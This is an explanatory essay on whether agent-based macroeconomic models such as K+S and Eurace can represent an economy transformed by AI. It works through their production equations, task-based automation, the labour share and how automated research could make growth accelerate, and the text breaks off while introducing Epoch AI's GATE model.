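# Whether agent-based macroeconomic models can represent transformative AI

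## Agent-based macroeconomic models and what transformative AI asks of them

An agent-based macroeconomic model is a computer simulation of an economy in which many separate agents (households, firms, banks and usually a government) each follow their own rules. Economy-wide outcomes such as output, unemployment and inflation arise from the agents' interactions, with no built-in assumption that markets balance. Central banks began to use the method seriously after the financial crisis of 2007–09. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) surveys research from 24 of them, mainly on financial stability. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) proposes an agent-based model to estimate how Britain's climate targets would affect growth and inequality.

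Some modellers now apply the method to automation by AI. New Consensus' *What happens when AI can do most jobs better than humans?* presents CrashLab, a simulator with a million households, 50,000 firms, three banks and one government that lets users test a universal basic income, a job guarantee or different taxes. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, compares taxes on robots, AI usage and wealth as machines take over a growing share of the work. Policymakers have reason to want such comparisons soon. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that hundreds of economists urged immediate action in July 2026. Wossnig lists American proposals including the investor Mark Cuban's federal charge per token (the unit in which providers meter AI usage) and a three per cent levy on revenue from model use, which Dario Amodei of the AI company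 Anthropic has floated.

A simulation will return numbers even for scenarios it cannot represent. *Schumpeter Meeting Keynes* (Dosi, Fagiolo and Roventini, 2009) sets out what economists now call the K+S model, which combines innovation by firms with consumer demand. To simulate an economy run by AI, a user could raise the output per worker of each new machine a thousandfold, and the program would still produce figures for growth and unemployment. But every machine in the model would still need some labour, every invention would still come from paid researchers, and every consumer would still be a person spending a wage or an unemployment benefit. Whether the figures are informative about transformative AI depends on which of these features matter and on what "represent" means.

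### What is inside such a model

In *Quantitative agent-based models*, Farmer (2025) describes how a modeller builds an agent-based model: pick the agents that matter and give each a method for making decisions, write the markets and institutions into software, and then let the agents interact over time. The decision methods are often simple rules of thumb. Farmer gives an example that is easy to program but awkward to write as an equation: a house seller asks about 5 per cent more than comparable houses have recently fetched, cuts the price by about 10 per cent if nobody has bought after a month or so, and keeps cutting until the house sells or she gives up.

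A run proceeds in discrete periods. In each period, the agents act on the information they have, and the program works out the consequences, which feed into the next period's decisions. The economy-wide figures are sums and averages over the agents. GDP, for example, is the total of what the firms produced, and unemployment is the number of people no firm hired. Any rise and fall in output comes from firms and households reacting to one another, not from a business cycle written into the program. Chance also affects outcomes such as whether a firm's research succeeds, so two runs from the same starting point will differ. Modellers therefore repeat the run many times and report the average and the spread. Dosi and colleagues used one hundred repetitions.

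Models differ in how closely their agents resemble real households and firms. Dosi and colleagues modelled a small economy and based its rules, but not its population, on evidence about how firms behave. Data-driven models instead build their households and firms from survey records. The prototype in *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* covers all the OECD countries and tracks the income and wealth of each of its thousands or millions of agents.

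The standard alternative to an agent-based model is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model. In its textbook form, a single household represents all households and chooses how much to work, spend and save to maximise its wellbeing over time, while prices adjust until every market balances. The modeller solves for this equilibrium and then studies how outside shocks disturb it. Newer versions include many households with different incomes, but modellers still solve for an equilibrium. Farmer argues that agent-based models can include far more realistic detail because nobody has to compute an optimum. The usual complaint, which Wossnig acknowledges, is that this detail brings too many adjustable parameters, and that modellers check the results only against broad regularities in past data. Agent-based models are appealing for studying transformative AI because they don't require equilibrium,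 and an economy where workers lose jobs faster than they can find new ones may spend a long time out of equilibrium.

### One period of the K+S model

The K+S model has since grown into a family of models, and *Agent-based Macroeconomics* (Dosi and Roventini, 2025) is a book-length introduction to them. The 2009 version is the easiest to follow. It has two industries. Firms in one make machines, and firms in the other use machines and labour to make a single consumer good. The workers are also the consumers, and a government collects taxes and pays unemployment benefit. Each period has seven steps.

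1. Machine makers spend a fixed share of their past sales on research, partly to invent better machines and partly to copy competitors. Success is a matter of chance, with better odds for firms that spend more.
2. They advertise. Each sends a brochure with the price and productivity of its machine to its existing customers and to a random sample of new ones.
3. Consumer-goods firms decide how much to produce, in the simplest version by expecting the same demand as last period. If their machines cannot produce that much, they order more. They also replace an old machine when the saving in labour cost would repay the price of a new one quickly enough. They choose a supplier from the brochures they have seen.
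4. Firms in both industries hire the workers their plans require and start producing. If the plans require fewer workers than there are, the rest are unemployed.
5. The market for the consumer good opens. Firms with lower prices and fewer unfilled orders gain market share, but gradually, because consumers do not see every price.
6. Firms with almost no market share, or with debts larger than their liquid assets, close. New firms take their places, one for one.
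7. The new machines arrive, ready for use in the next period.

The program then adds everything up and starts again.

Wages are firms' main cost in step 4. Together with unemployment benefit, they also fund all consumer spending in step 5, since workers in this version save nothing and nobody lives on profits. A firm that installs a labour-saving machine therefore lowers its own costs but, unless wages rise elsewhere to make up the difference, also reduces demand for the industry as a whole. This loop is the model's main attraction for anyone who studies automation. It also drives the best-known result in Dosi and colleagues' paper, that policies encouraging innovation could not sustain long-run growth in their simulations without government support for demand.

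### Eurace and balanced books

Eurace is a larger model of a European-style economy. *Digital Innovation and its Potential Consequences* (Bertani, Raberto and colleagues, 2021) describes the version developed in Genoa. Households in Eurace work and shop, as in the K+S model, but they also own government bonds and shares in firms and banks. Banks create deposits whenever they lend, up to a limit that depends on their capital. The Genoa team added another kind of firm, the digital asset developer, which hires graduates to write software and licenses it to manufacturers. Better software makes it easier for manufacturers to replace workers with machines.

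Every agent in Eurace has a balance sheet, and a model with balance sheets can be stock-flow consistent, meaning that every payment is someone's receipt and every financial asset is someone's liability. Wossnig shows this in two tables whose columns are households, firms, government and the rest of the world. In the table of payments, wages are a plus for households and an equal minus for firms, so the row sums to zero. In the table of holdings, deposits and government bonds also sum to zero, because one party's claim is another's debt. Only the physical capital stock remains after all the claims cancel.

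Suppose a firm replaces its bookkeeper with an AI service from a foreign company. In a stock-flow consistent model, the wage disappears from both the firm's payments and a household's receipts. The licence fee appears as a payment at home and a receipt abroad, and if the foreign company saves the money, its financial claims on others grow. A basic income for the bookkeeper likewise has to come from taxes, government assets or new public debt. Recording both sides of each payment avoids a common error in discussions of automation, which is to note that the worker loses the money without tracing where it goes.

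A model with balanced accounts still needs an assumption about what adjusts when people plan to spend less than firms plan to produce. This assumption is called the model's closure. In Wossnig's model, the economy always produces at its potential, and investment absorbs whatever income people do not spend. In the K+S model, firms produce what they expect to sell, so weak spending leads to lower output and fewer jobs. Both closures are legitimate accounting, but they would produce very different results for an economy in which millions of people lose their wages, so Wossnig presents the model's results as conditional on its closure.

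### Three tests

Transformative AI here means AI that can do nearly all economically useful work and that affects growth and employment at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define it more narrowly as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth. They show that, under almost any standard assumptions, such AI would end two regularities that economists have built growth theory on since the 1950s: a roughly constant growth rate of output per person and a roughly constant labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers). These regularities are also part of the historical data against which modellers check their models.

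This definition puts three separate demands on a model.

Most obviously, a model must still determine what gets produced, who receives the income and who buys the output as the share of tasks done by machines approaches 100 per cent. A model can give sensible results when machines do 30 per cent of the work and fail at 99 per cent, for example because its households have no income except wages.

AI systems might also be economic actors themselves. One might do a job under a contract, set a company's prices or buy computing power and services for itself. New Consensus lists households, firms, banks and a government as the agents in CrashLab, but no AI systems. AI enters the model as something that firms adopt to cut labour costs. That may be enough for some purposes, since an economy could automate nearly all its work while people still own every firm and make every purchase. A model might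 therefore represent automation adequately without representing AI systems as economic actors at all.

A model of transformative AI may also need to represent very fast capability growth. Trammell and Korinek put the historical growth of labour-augmenting technology in the developed world at about 2 per cent a year. In their simplest case of full substitution, growth depends on how many machines a machine can build in a year, and if that number keeps rising, the stock of machines might double in one year and triple in the next. Rules of thumb such as "expect last period's demand" would work poorly in such an economy. Full automation could also arrive slowly. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines able to do all work can be built at any cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable, even without a sudden leap in AI.

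Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, include an "extreme" scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In that scenario, GDP growth reaches 15 per cent a year, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They attach no probability to it. Even this scenario is far from near-total automation, because it leaves physical work largely to people.

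### Three senses of "represent"

People who disagree about whether a model can represent transformative AI often mean different things by the word.

The weakest sense in which a model can represent a scenario is that it can *express* it, meaning that its variables can describe the scenario and a user can enter it as an input. Korinek and colleagues do this openly with a model that is not agent-based and has two groups of workers and competitive markets for goods. The user supplies a path for five quantities, including which tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it and how much it raises productivity on each task, along with two settings for how hard it is for workers to change jobs and how slowly wages adjust. The model then calculates GDP, wages and unemployment.

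In a more demanding sense, a model represents a scenario only if its own mechanisms generate the outcome. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce a runaway acceleration in which AI research speeds up AI research, because it omits some of the feedback between research and automation. They also acknowledge that it cannot produce a slump in which displaced workers spend less and other people lose their jobs as a result. The K+S model has the mechanism for that kind of slump, since wages are its consumers' main income. It is less clear whether it has anything like the research feedback, because its inventions come from hired researchers and random draws.

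In the third sense, a finding is *robust* if it survives reasonable changes of assumption. Dosi and colleagues looked for policy conclusions that were "robust to reasonable changes in the parameters", and only in set-ups where the simulated data resembled real data. No one has data from an economy with transformative AI, so testing robustness there depends more on varying the assumptions, which must include the closure and the decision rules as well as the numerical settings. Robustness also has to be judged separately for each claim a model supports. Wossnig's main runs hold the AI rent (what the owners of AI models earn above the competitive cost of the computing and labour used) at about an eighth of output. If the rent instead grows with automation, it rises to a quarter of output, and in the extreme approaches half. The taxes that could reach the rent in the main runs still reach it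 but raise far more money, so the finding about which taxes work is robust to this change, while any revenue estimate is not.

How much a model must generate itself depends on the question it is used to answer. A finance ministry that wants to compare two taxes along an agreed path of automation can supply that path as an input, so long as the model generates the responses of households and firms and the ranking of the taxes is robust. Someone who asks whether automation would speed itself up needs a model that generates the path, because the path is what they are asking about.

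## Production when machines can do nearly every task

The production equations of an agent-based model determine how many people firms have to hire, and therefore whether a user who sets automation to 99 or 100 per cent gets a meaningful answer. As written, neither the K+S model nor Eurace can reach full automation. In the K+S model every machine needs workers to run it, and in Eurace machines can replace factory workers but not graduates.

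### Why the K+S model always needs workers

Dosi and colleagues give each machine a labour productivity coefficient, A, the output per worker on that machine. A firm that wants to make Q units hires Q/A workers, and each unit costs w/A, where w is the wage. Machine makers have their own coefficient, B. They need 1/B workers to build a machine and charge the labour cost, w/B, plus a 4 per cent mark-up.

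Suppose output per worker, A, is 100 and a firm plans to make 10,000 units, so it hires 100 workers. If it switches to machines that raise A to 100,000, it needs a tenth of one worker's time. The labour it needs falls with every rise in A but would reach zero only if A were infinite.

Needing even a tenth of a worker limits growth, although that is close enough to zero for counting the jobs in one factory. Output of the consumer good can never exceed A times the number of workers, and the supply of workers is fixed. A firm that buys a second identical machine but hires nobody to run it produces nothing extra. Machine makers depend on labour even more, because they use no machines. Every machine in the K+S model therefore takes workers to build and run, and once everyone has a job, the economy grows only as fast as research raises A and B.

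The equation also fixes how firms divide their revenue. Wages are the only production cost, and firms set prices by adding a mark-up to that cost. With a mark-up of 25 per cent, production workers receive 80 per cent of the price of each unit sold, whether A is 100 or 100,000, because A changes the wage cost and the price by the same proportion. Only a change in mark-ups can alter the split. In the simulations, Dosi and colleagues also made wages rise one for one with average productivity. This suits an economy with a stable labour share, but it also means that no increase in A can produce the collapse in the labour share that Trammell and Korinek expect from transformative AI.

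### Eurace: software that makes workers easier to replace

In the Genoa version of Eurace, Bertani and colleagues model digital progress as a rise in the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines replace workers in production. Whenever a software developer's research succeeds, the elasticity rises by a fixed amount in the factories that use its product. Each factory then chooses the cheapest mix of machines and labour. Machines are the cheaper input in this model, so factories buy more of them and employ fewer people.

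The standard formula for this kind of production, with equal weights on machines (K) and labour (L) and an elasticity of e, is:

Y = [½ K^((e−1)/e) + ½ L^((e−1)/e)]^(e/(e−1))

Machines can produce on their own if the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is above 1, but some labour is essential if it is below 1. When machines (K) and labour (L) both equal 1, output is 1 at any elasticity. If L falls to 0.001 while K stays at 1, output at an elasticity of 2 falls to about 0.27, and it would still be 0.25 with no labour at all. At an elasticity of 0.6, the same cut reduces output to about 0.003, and even an unlimited stock of machines would then raise it by only about 1.5 per cent.

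Bertani and colleagues compared a scenario with no digital investment to four in which software research had successively higher odds of success. They ran each scenario for 20 simulated years with 20 random seeds, for 100 runs in total.

Unemployment was similar in all five scenarios for the first ten years, so a ten-year simulation would have suggested that the pace of progress made little difference to jobs. After that, the elasticity rose well above 1 in the two fastest scenarios, factories replaced workers on a large scale, and unemployment reached what Bertani and colleagues call critical levels. In the slowest of the four digital scenarios, unemployment stayed close to its level in the scenario without digital investment.

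Prices rose throughout the scenario with no digital investment and fell in the long run in the three fastest scenarios. Cheaper goods increased sales, and makers of machines and software hired more people, but these gains made up for only part of the job losses in factories. In the fastest scenario, sales stopped growing after year 14, when mass unemployment began to hold back spending. The concentration of production in a few large firms doubled even without digital investment, and it rose further in the fastest scenario because early adopters of better software cut their costs and won customers from their competitors. The software market became concentrated too. In a run that Bertani and colleagues present as typical, one of three developers ended up with almost all the customers, even though its rivals at times gave their licences away.

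The results also depend on how progress enters the production equation. *The productivity and unemployment effects of the digital transformation* (Bertani, Raberto and Teglio, 2020) uses an earlier version of the model, in which software raises the productivity of machines and labour together. When Bertani and colleagues compared the two versions, fast progress caused more unemployment in the earlier one. Firms in that version needed fewer machines as well as fewer workers, so machine makers had less reason to hire.

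One group kept its jobs in every scenario: workers with the two highest levels of education. This follows from the production equation, which has two parts:

Output = the smaller of (what machines and non-graduates can make) and (what the graduate staff can support)

Bertani and colleagues assume that engineers, marketers and other graduate staff work without machines, and that nobody else can do their jobs. If each graduate can support 100 units of output and a firm has ten graduates, it cannot make more than 1,000 units, however good its software is. The number of graduates therefore caps output for the whole economy. An elasticity above 1 makes factory workers dispensable but does not remove this cap.

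They made this choice to focus on manufacturing, but it is a poor fit for AI. In their introduction, they describe automating decision-making as the main purpose of the new digital technologies. Trammell and Korinek cite a study of 11 job groups in which scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models. In the "extreme" scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI takes over cognitive rather than physical work, which is the reverse of what Eurace allows.

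### The last few per cent of tasks

A task-based equation avoids deciding in advance which group of workers is irreplaceable. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into very small tasks. People can do every task, and machines can do a fraction I of them, the automation share. If one unit of machinery does as much of a task as one worker, output is:

Y = [(1−I)^(1/e) L^((e−1)/e) + I^(1/e) K^((e−1)/e)]^(e/(e−1))

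The parameter e measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it below 1 because most products need all of their tasks. For example, a restaurant can't stay open for long without washing dishes, however much food it can cook.

With unlimited machines and e below 1, the second term disappears and output reaches a ceiling:

Y = L (1−I)^(1/(e−1))

With one unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.6, the ceiling on output is about 1,800 when machines can do 95 per cent of tasks and 100,000 when they can do 99 per cent. There is no ceiling when they can do every task. The ceiling rises because automation lets people concentrate on fewer tasks. At 95 per cent, the same workforce can do 20 times as much of each remaining task as when it had to do everything, and at 99 per cent it can do 100 times as much. Output can rise by even more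 than that because abundant machine work partly makes up for scarce human work.

No economy has unlimited machines, so the table below applies the same equation to finite amounts. Labour is again 1 and the elasticity 0.6.

| Machines per worker | Output at 95% automation | Output at 99% | Output at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 101 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 7,600 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,750 | 75,000 | 1,000,000 |
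| Unlimited | 1,800 | 100,000 | No ceiling |

Automating the last 5 per cent of tasks raises output by only about a tenth when there are 100 machines per worker, but multiplies it by more than 500 when there are a million. The effect is large only when machines are abundant enough to make human labour the main constraint on output. A modeller who tests an equation with today's amount of capital could easily conclude that automating 95 per cent of tasks is close enough to full automation.

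The height of the ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. At 95 per cent automation, the ceiling is 400 if the elasticity is 0.5 and 3.2 million if it is 0.8. So a simulation that uses this equation cannot give a reliable figure for maximum output. But for any elasticity below 1, output has a ceiling until machines can do every task.

The equation also stops working when machines are scarce. At 99 per cent automation, it applies only if there are at least 99 machines per worker. With fewer, it is efficient for some people to do tasks that machines could do, and output is K + L. With ten machines per worker, for example, the equation gives a wage of about 0.02, but the correct wage is 1, the same as the return on a machine.

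Korinek and Suh conclude that wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the building of machines. In their scenario with full automation after 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before the 20 years are up. With full automation after five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. Wages also collapse in this scenario, but they start to recover around year nine, once the economy has built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

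### Machines that build machines

Growth is still limited if the consumer-goods industry is automated but people have to build the machines. Trammell and Korinek examine what happens when machines can do that work too. In their simplest case, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so total output is the sum of what each produces. Part of that output goes into new machines, which help to build more machines.

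With the settings Korinek and Suh use, 100 machines produce output worth 50 machines each year. Households invest 56 per cent of it in 28 new machines and consume the rest. Ten old machines wear out, so the stock grows by 18 per cent a year and doubles in a little over four years. Growth doesn't slow as machines accumulate, because they no longer need workers to be useful. People's share of income falls towards zero, since their output stays roughly constant while the machines' output keeps growing.

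None of this growth requires a new invention, unlike growth at full employment in the K+S model. With continuing invention, it would accelerate.

Machine-making could also become fully automatic while consumer goods still require people. Trammell and Korinek find that the stock of machines then grows rapidly, but labour still limits consumption if machines and people are poor substitutes in making consumer goods. If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, consumption does grow quickly and the labour share stays constant. For example, if machines received a third of the income in the consumer-goods industry, 18 per cent growth in machines would mean 6 per cent growth in consumption. They set this case aside because it requires that exact elasticity. Still, it shows why a model with two industries, such as K+S, needs a separate automation share for each.

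### Land, energy and human-only work

Machines that build machines still need land, energy and minerals. Trammell and Korinek represent these with a fixed factor called "land" that receives a constant share of income. Long-run growth then equals the rate of technological progress divided by land's share. If that share is 5 per cent and technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the economy grows by 20 per cent a year. Without automation, the same calculation gives about 1.5 per cent. Even with automation, growth eventually stops if technology does not improve.

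The limit is tighter if other inputs cannot easily replace natural resources, because output cannot keep growing faster than the economy's efficiency in using those resources. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is distant. Natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income, with no clear upward trend, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth's surface.

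Energy is plentiful in principle, according to these figures, but they don't measure how quickly an economy could start using it. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are often far below 1 over short periods and much higher over longer ones. If the stock of machines doubles every four years, power companies and mines have little time to adjust, so the short-run estimates may be the relevant ones. A model of very fast growth should therefore limit both how quickly energy supply can expand and how large it can eventually become.

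A fixed resource can also hurt workers long before it stops growth. Korinek and Suh model a scenario in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks always remain for people. Wages rise indefinitely in this scenario, but if a fixed resource with a 10 per cent share of income is added, they peak after about ten years. After 25 years, labour is no longer scarcer than machines, because the resource limits how many machines are worth building.

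The other constraint is work that machines cannot do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest tasks limit output, however plentiful the others become. In their simulations of the US economy, with automation in both production and research, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only after machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth will accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of these tasks.

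Jones and Tonetti base their settings on the history of US industries, which is more evidence than most growth models of AI have. However, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify which tasks had been automated, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that their numbers may change. Their two dates also depend on two assumed speeds of automation. Whatever the speed, a few unautomated tasks can limit total output if tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

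The effect of automating nearly every task depends on which tasks are left. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In this analysis, the economy eventually automates all the bottlenecks and may leave some supplementary work to people. Growth then depends on the expansion of computing power, and the labour share falls to zero.

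Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI as work that people might keep even after machines could do it. Making steel doesn't require religious services, but if the law required a human engineer to approve every new power station, a shortage of engineers would slow down everything that uses electricity. A single equation that combines all tasks with a low elasticity of substitution treats religious services and engineers' approval as equally essential to making steel. A model should instead treat religious services as a separate product that households buy, and include engineers' approval among the tasks needed to build a power station.

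Some economists expect new kinds of work to replace the old, as they have in the past. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine small tasks that already existed. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, involves deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. Trammell and Korinek add that once machines have every human ability that matters for work, they can do the new jobs too. A model should therefore reserve new jobs for humans only if there is a reason to, such as a law, a preference for human service or a lasting gap in what machines can do.

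### The production block of a repaired model

A repaired model would keep the K+S model's separate firms and its two industries but replace A and B with a list of tasks for each product. In each period, a firm would go through the following steps:

1. For each task, the firm compares the cost of paying a person with the cost of using machines, including computing power and energy. Tasks that law or custom reserves for people stay with people.
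2. It automates a task if the savings repay the investment soon enough. Dosi and colleagues already use a rule of this kind for replacing old machines, with a limit of three periods.
3. It hires people and obtains machines, computing power and energy. If these run short, people do some of the tasks that machines could have done.
4. It produces an amount that depends on how much of each task it has completed, with a low elasticity between essential tasks.

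Machine makers follow the same steps with their own task lists and use both machines and people. The lists include cognitive and physical tasks, so either kind can be automated first. Firms' decisions determine the share of tasks that are automated, which can reach 100 per cent in one industry before the other. Firms in that industry can then produce without hiring anyone.

A model needs an explicit limit on computing power. In slides for his paper, Restrepo gives each kind of work a computing requirement and caps the total computing power available to the economy. Computing power used to design machines cannot keep a shop's accounts at the same time, so firms have to compete for it. Most agent-based models already track who owns a machine and how much it can produce, and they could track computing power in the same way.

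At least one agent-based model already represents production as a list of tasks. *Innovation and Employment* (Neves, Campos and Silva, 2019) simulates firms that choose ten tasks at each step and can use robots for some of them after learning how. It takes the share of tasks that robots could ever do from a McKinsey report, which counted only technologies that already existed, so some tasks in the model always require humans. To study transformative AI, a modeller would have to let that share rise to as much as 100 per cent.

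Even with these changes, an agent-based model may not produce the 18 per cent growth that Korinek and Suh find. In their model, a single household plans its whole future and chooses to invest 56 per cent of output. In an agent-based model, no one agent sets investment for the whole economy, and firms add machines only when they expect to sell more. An economy whose machines can build more machines may therefore grow slowly if firms do not expect enough customers.

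## Innovation and the speed of growth

An economy whose machines build machines can grow quickly without new inventions. Whether its growth also speeds up depends on how fast the machines improve and whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Firms in the K+S model invest in research, but the model's rules limit the size of each invention and the number of attempts, no matter who does the research.

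### How firms invent in the K+S model

Only machine makers do research. In the main version of Dosi and colleagues' model, each of the 50 machine makers spends 4 per cent of its previous period's sales on researchers, who earn the market wage. Firms split this budget equally between inventing and copying, except for the most advanced firms, which have nobody to copy and spend it all on inventing. The 4 per cent share never changes, which fits evidence that research budgets in real industries are fairly stable.

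The probability that a firm invents something is:

P = 1 − exp(−0.3 × spending on invention)

Spending of 1 gives a probability of 26 per cent, 5 gives 78 per cent and 10 gives 95 per cent.

A successful firm gets a prototype. The program draws one percentage change for A, the output per worker on the firm's machines, and another for B, the output per worker in making them. Both draws come from a Beta(3,3) distribution between −15 and +15 per cent, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero, so half of all draws lower productivity. Only about one in 28 raises it by more than 10 per cent, and gains close to 15 per cent almost never occur.

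The odds of copying follow the same formula. A firm that succeeds can copy a competitor's technology, and the competitor is most likely to be one similar to itself. The firm then compares its current machine with whatever it has invented or copied, and sells the one that offers customers the best combination of price and labour cost. Because firms discard bad prototypes, productivity rises over time even though the average productivity change they draw is zero.

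### How new machines spread

An invention affects the wider economy only when consumer-goods firms buy it. They replace an old machine if:

price of new machine ÷ saving in labour cost per unit ≤ 3

For example, if a new machine costs 12 and the labour cost per unit on the old one is 10, the firm replaces the old machine once the new one cuts that cost to 6. It also scraps any machine older than 20 periods. Delivery takes one period. Firms short of cash can borrow until their debt is twice their sales, and they put expansion ahead of replacement. Dosi and colleagues also cap how fast a firm's capital can grow in one period, based on the highest growth rates found in studies of real firms.

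The payback rule barely distinguishes a large improvement from an enormous one, because a machine ten times as productive as the old one already saves 90 per cent of the labour cost, and one a thousand times as productive saves 99.9 per cent. The rules also leave out the work of reorganising a business around new technology. A firm with enough money could replace all its outdated machines in one period, even if the new ones required a completely different way of working.

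### The ceiling on growth

A machine maker can raise A by at most 15 per cent per period through its own inventions. If a period is a year, that is also the annual limit. If it is a quarter, four maximum draws in a row would raise A by 75 per cent in a year.

Dosi and colleagues never state how long a period is. They isolate business cycles using a statistical filter with standard settings for quarterly data. But output in their main version grows by about 2.5 per cent per period, which is plausible for a year and would mean more than 10 per cent annual growth if periods were quarters. A machine life of 20 periods and a payback limit of three also make more sense in years. The 15 per cent limit is therefore better read as annual.

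Copying can give a lagging firm a larger gain than this, but it cannot improve on the best existing technology. Even a firm that drew the maximum every time would need 50 periods to raise output per worker a thousandfold. At the average growth rate in the main version, total output takes about 275 periods to grow that much.

In one set of experiments, Dosi and colleagues varied how rich the opportunities for invention were. They moved the hump of the distribution towards losses or towards gains but kept the range at plus or minus 15 per cent. Average growth per period was:

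| Technological opportunities | Growth per period | Increase in output over 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.95% | 7-fold |
| Main version | 2.52% | 12-fold |
| High | 3.15% | 23-fold |

Unemployment was also slightly lower when opportunities were richer. Changing the odds of getting a draw had a smaller effect. Growth was 2.31 per cent under poor search capabilities and 2.68 per cent under good ones. Broad patents, which stop firms from inventing anything close to a competitor's technology, cut growth to 1.63 per cent. The fastest growth in any experiment, 3.76 per cent, came from giving new machine makers better technology when they enter the market. These differences matter over a century, but all the results are far below the 15 per cent annual growth in Korinek and colleagues' "extreme" scenario.

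A user could easily get faster growth by widening the range of draws to, say, −15 to +300 per cent. In the terms of the opening section, the model would then express fast growth without generating it, because the large inventions would come from the user's settings and nothing in the simulation would explain them. The simulation also could not show when the acceleration would begin, whether it would last or what might slow it down.

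Letting firms hire AI researchers would not solve the problem either. Research spending affects only a firm's chance of getting a draw, and each firm gets at most one draw per period. A firm that spends 10 already has a 95 per cent chance, so a thousand times more research would raise that chance by only five percentage points and would not make its inventions any larger.

In the model, computing power is not an input to research. The model also doesn't represent algorithms separately from physical machines, although a better algorithm can improve millions of existing computers at once. Better technology never makes the model's researchers more productive, because neither A nor B appears in the formula for research. Eurace does include software developers, but they need human graduates to do their research.

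### When research speeds itself up

Growth economists usually describe research with an idea-production equation. The version that Trammell and Korinek use can be written as:

g = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

Here g is the growth rate of technology, A is its current level, R is the amount of research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results.

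If people do the research and β is above zero, growth fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the population growth rate. If λ/β is one-third and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, technology improves by about 0.33 per cent a year.

The feedback changes when machines can do the research. Better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more machines, which add to research effort. With a constant population and a stock of machines that grows in line with technology, the equation becomes:

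g ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, because better technology then speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of further progress slows it down. The next table shows how the growth rate changes each time technology doubles, with a starting rate of 10 per cent and a λ of 0.5.

| λ/β | Start | Technology ×2 | ×4 | ×8 | ×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
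| 3/5 | 10% | 7.9% | 6.3% | 5% | 4% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 17% | 23% | 30% |

These ratios come from estimates that Trammell and Korinek review, except for 1, which is the dividing line. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put λ/β at about one-third for the economy as a whole. Ekerdt and Wu raise it to about three-fifths by allowing for a decline in researchers' average ability as more people entered the profession. That correction suits AI, since a developer can run more copies of its best model without lowering average ability. For semiconductors, the ratio is about 5 if none of the industry's progress came from research elsewhere. Eth and Davidson's review suggests that it is above 1 for AI software, where the computing power needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year.

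Automated research could accelerate in chips and software while slowing down in most other fields. A model that draws innovations for every technology from the same range cannot represent this difference.

Even a ratio of one-third allows a long burst of fast progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if the software were as efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Computing equipment accounts for less than 2 per cent of US GDP, so it has much room to grow. The burst might last long enough for researchers to automate the rest of the economy, after which growth would no longer depend on a supply of human workers.

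Automating production also makes acceleration easier. Suppose output is proportional to A × K^α, where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines, and a higher α means that production relies more on machines. Each doubling of A then eventually multiplies the stock of machines by 2^(1/(1−α)), which is 2.8 if α is one-third but about 1,000 if α is 0.9. A modeller therefore has to consider production as well as research to judge whether research will accelerate.

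Growth might still not accelerate, for several reasons. AI research may need data that only real economic activity can generate. Some experiments have to follow one another, so a million researchers may finish little sooner than a thousand. Trammell and Korinek model an extreme case in which research effort raises growth only up to a fixed limit. The K+S model is effectively an example, because extra research spending stops helping once every firm is almost certain of a draw. Automating research in such an economy moves growth closer to the limit but not past it. Trammell and Korinek add that the limit might rise if large AI systems can coordinate research better than teams of people.

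If inventions come faster, each one becomes obsolete sooner and earns less, which could also slow growth by giving firms less reason to pay for research. Trammell and Korinek cite a model in which partly automating research slows growth for this reason. Firms in the K+S model spend 4 per cent of sales on research whatever they expect to earn from it, so the model excludes this effect by assumption.

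### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) offers a possible replacement for the K+S model's research rules. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress, and its model links spending on AI to automation and growth. It is not agent-based. A single planner makes every decision on behalf of one representative household, in the following steps:

1. The planner divides the world's output between consumption, computer chips, research on chips, research on software and other capital.
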